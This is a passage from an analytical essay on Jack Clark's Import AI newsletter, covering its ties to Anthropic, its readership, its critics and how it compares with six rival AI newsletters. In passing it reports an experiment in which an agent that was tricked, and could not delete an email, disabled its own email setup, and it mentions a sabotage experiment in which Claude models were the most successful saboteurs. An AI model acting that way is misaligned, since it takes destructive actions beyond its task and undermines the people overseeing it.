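Clark replied on X that working with start-ups had led Anthropic to revise its views on regulation and shown it the importance of a single federal standard. He also told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. Within eight days, the dispute over Clark's newsletter essay had also drawn in Anthropic's chief executive. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) reported that Amodei had rejected the charge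 and aligned himself with Vice-President JD Vance.

Sacks's charge does not fit the essay very well. Clark asked for transparency rules that would bind his own company, and these would cost a small firm much less than licensing, which he had rejected in 2024. But they would also cost Anthropic little, since it already publishes detailed reports on its models, and they would force less open competitors to do the same. Clark also told his audience that a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things", which is closer to what Sacks was worried about. Clark's fear is probably sincere, since the boat experiment predates Anthropic by more than four years, but it could still benefit the company.

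### Does the newsletter serve the company?

The argument that Import AI serves Anthropic's interests rests more on Clark's general message than on individual reviews. He tells readers every week that AI is extremely powerful and improving fast, and that governments should prepare for it. This makes Anthropic's products seem valuable and its advice necessary. Some of the new capacity he called for in the IMF lecture would run Claude.

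The newsletter also makes Clark more believable when he speaks for Anthropic. Willison, the programmer who reported that LLaMA could run on a laptop, normally ignores grand predictions from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he takes Clark more seriously than many other sources because of Import AI. That trust is useful to Anthropic even if Clark never writes a promotional item.

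Clark often reports bad results for Claude, which supports the view that he writes candidly about Anthropic. In issue 447, he wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models scored less than 10% of the human baseline on simple video games. He also covered an experiment in which researchers tried to trick AI agents, some of which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. One agent was asked to delete an email, could not do so, and disabled its own email setup. Clark compared the agents' reliability to that of language models in about 2020.

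He is also willing to feature competitors prominently. The model that corrected the physicists in his IMF lecture was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) opened with a British government finding that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in hacking ability. This is bad news for a company that sells closed models, although it also supports the argument that open ones are dangerous. The issue's headline also mentioned a policy plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

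Some of Clark's opinions would cost Anthropic money if governments acted on them. In issue 421, he covered a plan for halting AI development and wrote that society should "definitely" be able to slow or stop it. He also warned of an economy run by "a tiny set of people attached to some supercomputers", a group that could easily include him.

The evidence for Clark's candour is stronger in individual items, many of which a company newsletter would not include. His broader views on how much AI matters, and how soon, align with Anthropic's interests, so readers have good reason to check those claims against sources with less at stake.

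### After the stock market filing

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Clark did not mention the filing in issues 479 to 482 of Import AI. If he were using the newsletter to promote the company, the weeks after the filing would have been a good time to promote it more. But US securities law restricts what companies and their executives can say around a share offering, which could explain his silence.

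His coverage of Claude barely changed. In issue 479 Clark reported that GPT-6 Astra had the best score on a test of fast decisions. In issue 481 he reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was the best AI system at spending money to train other models, though it was still behind a human researcher. In his item on the sabotage experiment, he named Claude Opus 5 as one of the two most successful saboteurs. In issue 482 he reported that Claude Opus 5 was the best at improving software for Huawei's chips but used more computing power than its closest rival.

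Investors might have noticed an item in issue 480 most. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence had used "a non-public Anthropic model" to prove a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Clark presented the proof as a sign of the singularity and did not mention that he had co-founded Anthropic.

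## Who reads Import AI, and how it compares with other AI newsletters

### Reader numbers

Import AI had more than 25,000 readers in 2022, according to Clark's speaker biography for an OECD event. As of February 2026, the biography on Import AI's old website put the number at 70,000 "each week". That figure dates from 2024 at the earliest, because the same biography includes positions that Clark left that year. The readership nearly tripled in four years or less. Clark gives no number on the newsletter's Substack "about" page.

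Both figures are self-reported and most likely count the addresses on a mailing list. Such a count includes subscribers who never open the email and misses people who read on jack-clark.net or follow a link from social media without subscribing. The newsletter also skips some weeks, so "each week" isn't literally true.

Few readers react in public. Issue 471, which included an item on the Hugging Face incident, drew 166 likes and 27 comments on Substack, and the IMF lecture drew 88 likes and 19 comments. Even 166 likes is only about one for every 400 claimed readers. Likes are a poor measure of reading, though, and Clark advertises commenting as a benefit for paying subscribers.

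Several things could explain the growth. ChatGPT made AI a subject of general interest, Anthropic became famous, and Clark moved to Substack, where writers recommend one another's newsletters. Ruder, who writes NLP News, a newsletter about language technology, names Import AI in *Recommendations* as one of three publications he reads and thinks his readers should too. Seltzer, of the newsletter Intuitive AI, also recommends it.

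### What people use it for

Neither reader figure is broken down by job or country, so the best evidence about the audience is what particular readers have done with the newsletter. One of the earliest of these readers was Muehlhauser, whose list of useful governance work Matthew van der Merwe reported in issue 230. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* praised the "well-informed coverage of important AI governance developments" in Import AI, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, and policy.ai, which came from a Georgetown University research centre where Clark was later a fellow.

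Muehlhauser put them under a heading about work he had found helpful, which suggests he read them for his job. But he added in a footnote that each example had presumably improved the odds of a good outcome "by only a very small amount", and that in most cases he couldn't be sure the effect was good. Van der Merwe's summary left out the footnote. The post is from the last weeks of 2020 or the first days of 2021, before Clark and his colleagues announced Anthropic, so the company's standing cannot explain the praise.

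Willison has used the newsletter more often. The page *12 posts tagged "jack-clark"* on his blog has entries from October 2022 to April 2025. Ten of the posts are just quotations, most of them apparently from Import AI. A few are technical, such as Clark's observation that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning could turn other models into reasoning models like R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. More often Willison quotes an opinion or a comparison. In January 2025 he quoted Clark's calculation that the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on data centres that year would have paid for eight James Webb space telescopes. In April he quoted a passage about Google DeepMind's safety research, in which Clark imagines Ford admitting that its cars might one day decide to run people over and calling this a long-term research challenge.

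Willison seems to value the newsletter for the kind of remark Clark puts under "Why this matters", since he can look up the papers Clark summarises and read them without help.

Journalists have found stories in Import AI. While Clark was at OpenAI, one journalist introduced him as the expert who "first flagged the paper in his weekly AI research newsletter". That sentence is still among the comments on the newsletter's old website. More recently, The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* was entirely about issue 455. The reporter credited Import AI in the first sentence, but the headline mentions Clark's job rather than his newsletter.

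In his introduction to the IMF lecture, Clark told subscribers that such speeches "draw heavily from the newsletter". Some of what he writes for subscribers therefore also reaches bankers and officials who may never have opened an issue.

### The newsletter's influence and the office's

Much of the attention Clark gets is due to Anthropic, and the two are hard to separate. For example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the forecast in issue 455, about AI systems that train their own successors, in the same week but didn't mention Import AI. Its journalists had interviewed Clark at Anthropic's headquarters, and their main news was a research agenda from the Anthropic Institute, which the company had shown them before anyone else. In it, the institute asks how company leaders and governments could hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a sudden and very fast improvement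 in AI systems. The institute also plans monthly reports on how AI is changing jobs.

Axios called the agenda partly "a positioning play" that would strengthen Anthropic's brand as the responsible AI company. Clark said he was trying to get himself and Anthropic ahead of the next big question. He had published a long newsletter essay on that question only days before. The essay prepared readers for the company's announcement, whether he planned that or was just preoccupied with the subject.

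The institute has also made the argument under its own name in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which combines public benchmarks with unpublished company data. According to that data, engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In the IMF lecture, which subscribers received as issue 477, Clark said that the company's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years.

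The Decoder reported that Clark also used company data in issue 455, from an internal Anthropic test in which models try to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Clark therefore uses material from the newsletter in his public work at Anthropic, as well as some company material in the newsletter.

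Clark's broadcast interviews are more clearly due to his position at Anthropic. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, introduced him to the American public radio audience as a founder of the company and asked him what AI companies should do about the risks. Producers would probably have wanted that interview even if he had never written a newsletter. Muehlhauser's praise and Willison's quotations, which began before Claude was on sale, are better evidence of interest in Import AI itself. Both his position and the newsletter may have contributed to the IMF's invitation.

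### What critics say

Critics have mostly targeted individual essays. David Sacks made his charge of regulatory capture after issue 431. Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who had written about automated research on his own blog, wrote a more technical reply to issue 455. According to The Decoder, Bradley expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists but not the higher skills, such as "research taste and creativity" and the ability to plan a long series of projects that leads to a breakthrough.

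Bradley's objection is to the weakest part of Clark's case, its reliance on benchmarks. Later evidence has favoured Clark, beginning with the TasteVal result in issue 476, which covers at least part of research taste. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, then examined a METR report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR had found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. None of this tests whether a model can plan years of research, so Bradley could still be right about that.

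In a comment on the old website, a reader asked for a clickable index of everything Clark had written, and Clark promised to set one up soon. In November 2026, he was still filing new issues there under "Uncategorized". An index would be useful because the newsletter has more than 480 issues.

### Import AI and six others

Several of Import AI's rivals promise to help readers avoid hype. The online teaching company DeepLearning.AI calls its newsletter The Batch "hype-free" in *Stay Ahead in AI*, an invitation to its users. Kurenkov, Liang and Bashir say in *An Exciting Announcement from Last Week in AI* that they want to help people tell what is hype and what isn't. The researcher Nathan Lambert's description of Interconnects, quoted in Sidestack's directory entry *Interconnects*, offers the cutting edge of AI "minus the hype". Clark puts the motto "Things will be weird. Be not afraid." at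 the top of his "about" page.

One person writes each of the other three newsletters in the table. Mowshowitz comments at length on other people's reports and forecasts. In *About the Ahead of AI Magazine*, Raschka calls his newsletter on machine learning research an independent project and asks readers to support it by subscribing. Willison writes about using AI models, especially for programming. *25 posts tagged "newsletter"* on his blog covers his free weekly edition and a monthly one for sponsors.

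| Newsletter | Writer | Employer or funding | Frequency | Main material | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import AI | Jack Clark | Anthropic; subscriptions | Most weeks | Research papers, policy, a short story | Free, optional paid tier |
| The Batch | Andrew Ng and staff | DeepLearning.AI | Weekly | News, trends and applications | Free |
| Last Week in AI | Andrey Kurenkov and colleagues | Sponsors and members | Weekly | News summaries, with a podcast | Free, optional membership |
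| Interconnects | Nathan Lambert | Subscriptions | Weekly | Analysis of new research and open models | Free; extras for $15 a month |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | Zvi Mowshowitz | Independent | Weekly, with extra posts | Long commentary | Free |
| Ahead of AI | Sebastian Raschka | Independent; subscriptions | Irregular | Explanations of research | Free and paid |
| Willison's newsletter | Simon Willison | Sponsors | Weekly and monthly | Models and programming tools | Weekly free; monthly $10 |

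Import AI's readership falls between the largest and smallest of these. DeepLearning.AI says in *Sign up for Data Points* that The Batch has the most subscribers of any AI newsletter in the world. Ahead of AI has more than 200,000 readers, according to the description Ruder reproduces, and Sidestack lists over 33,000 free subscribers for Interconnects. These numbers are no better audited than Clark's.

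Clark is the only one of these writers who helps run a leading AI company, but the others have interests of their own. DeepLearning.AI opened one 2026 issue of *The Batch Newsletter* with news of its own tool for finding gaps in a reader's skills. Last Week in AI's *Why subscribe?* includes an invitation to sponsors. Willison refused sponsorship for years because he feared it would hurt his credibility, then began selling a banner on his blog and a message at the top of his newsletter, and told readers why. Readers can see a sponsor's message in every issue, but most issues of Import AI don't mention Clark's stake in Anthropic, which is worth far more than any of these arrangements.

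Clark seldom writes about Anthropic's research, so readers get less inside information than they might expect from a co-founder. Instead, they get his choice of papers. Of the four items in issue 482, a general news summary would probably include only the one on Noeri, a start-up that had raised $110 million. Import AI is also the only newsletter in the table with a regular short story, where Clark can try out ideas he couldn't defend in an item.

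Import AI is less useful than The Batch or *Last Week in AI* for keeping up with products. Issue 482 describes how GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled a faulty simulator, but doesn't give their release dates or prices. By contrast, a May 2026 podcast episode listed in Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI* spends 93 minutes on a single week's news, including Google's new Gemini models and a defeat for Elon Musk.

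Clark, a former reporter, does little reporting in Import AI. In the items in issue 482, he quotes only the researchers and founders he is writing about, and he asks no outside expert whether their claims hold up. The Decoder's article on issue 455 included Bradley's objections along with Clark's argument. Lambert and Raschka can also explain a method in more depth than Clark can in a short item, and Lambert's paying subscribers get a monthly list of new open models and datasets.

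Another newsletter helps most with coverage of Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz worked through METR's findings about the company point by point, and complained that Anthropic had redacted some of the material. He is also quicker to compare forecasters with each other. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he compared new predictions from several of them and gave the sceptics a section. He is no more neutral than Clark, since he thinks AI systems that rapidly improve themselves would probably kill everyone, but when he applies that view to Anthropic's work, he isn't writing about his own employer.
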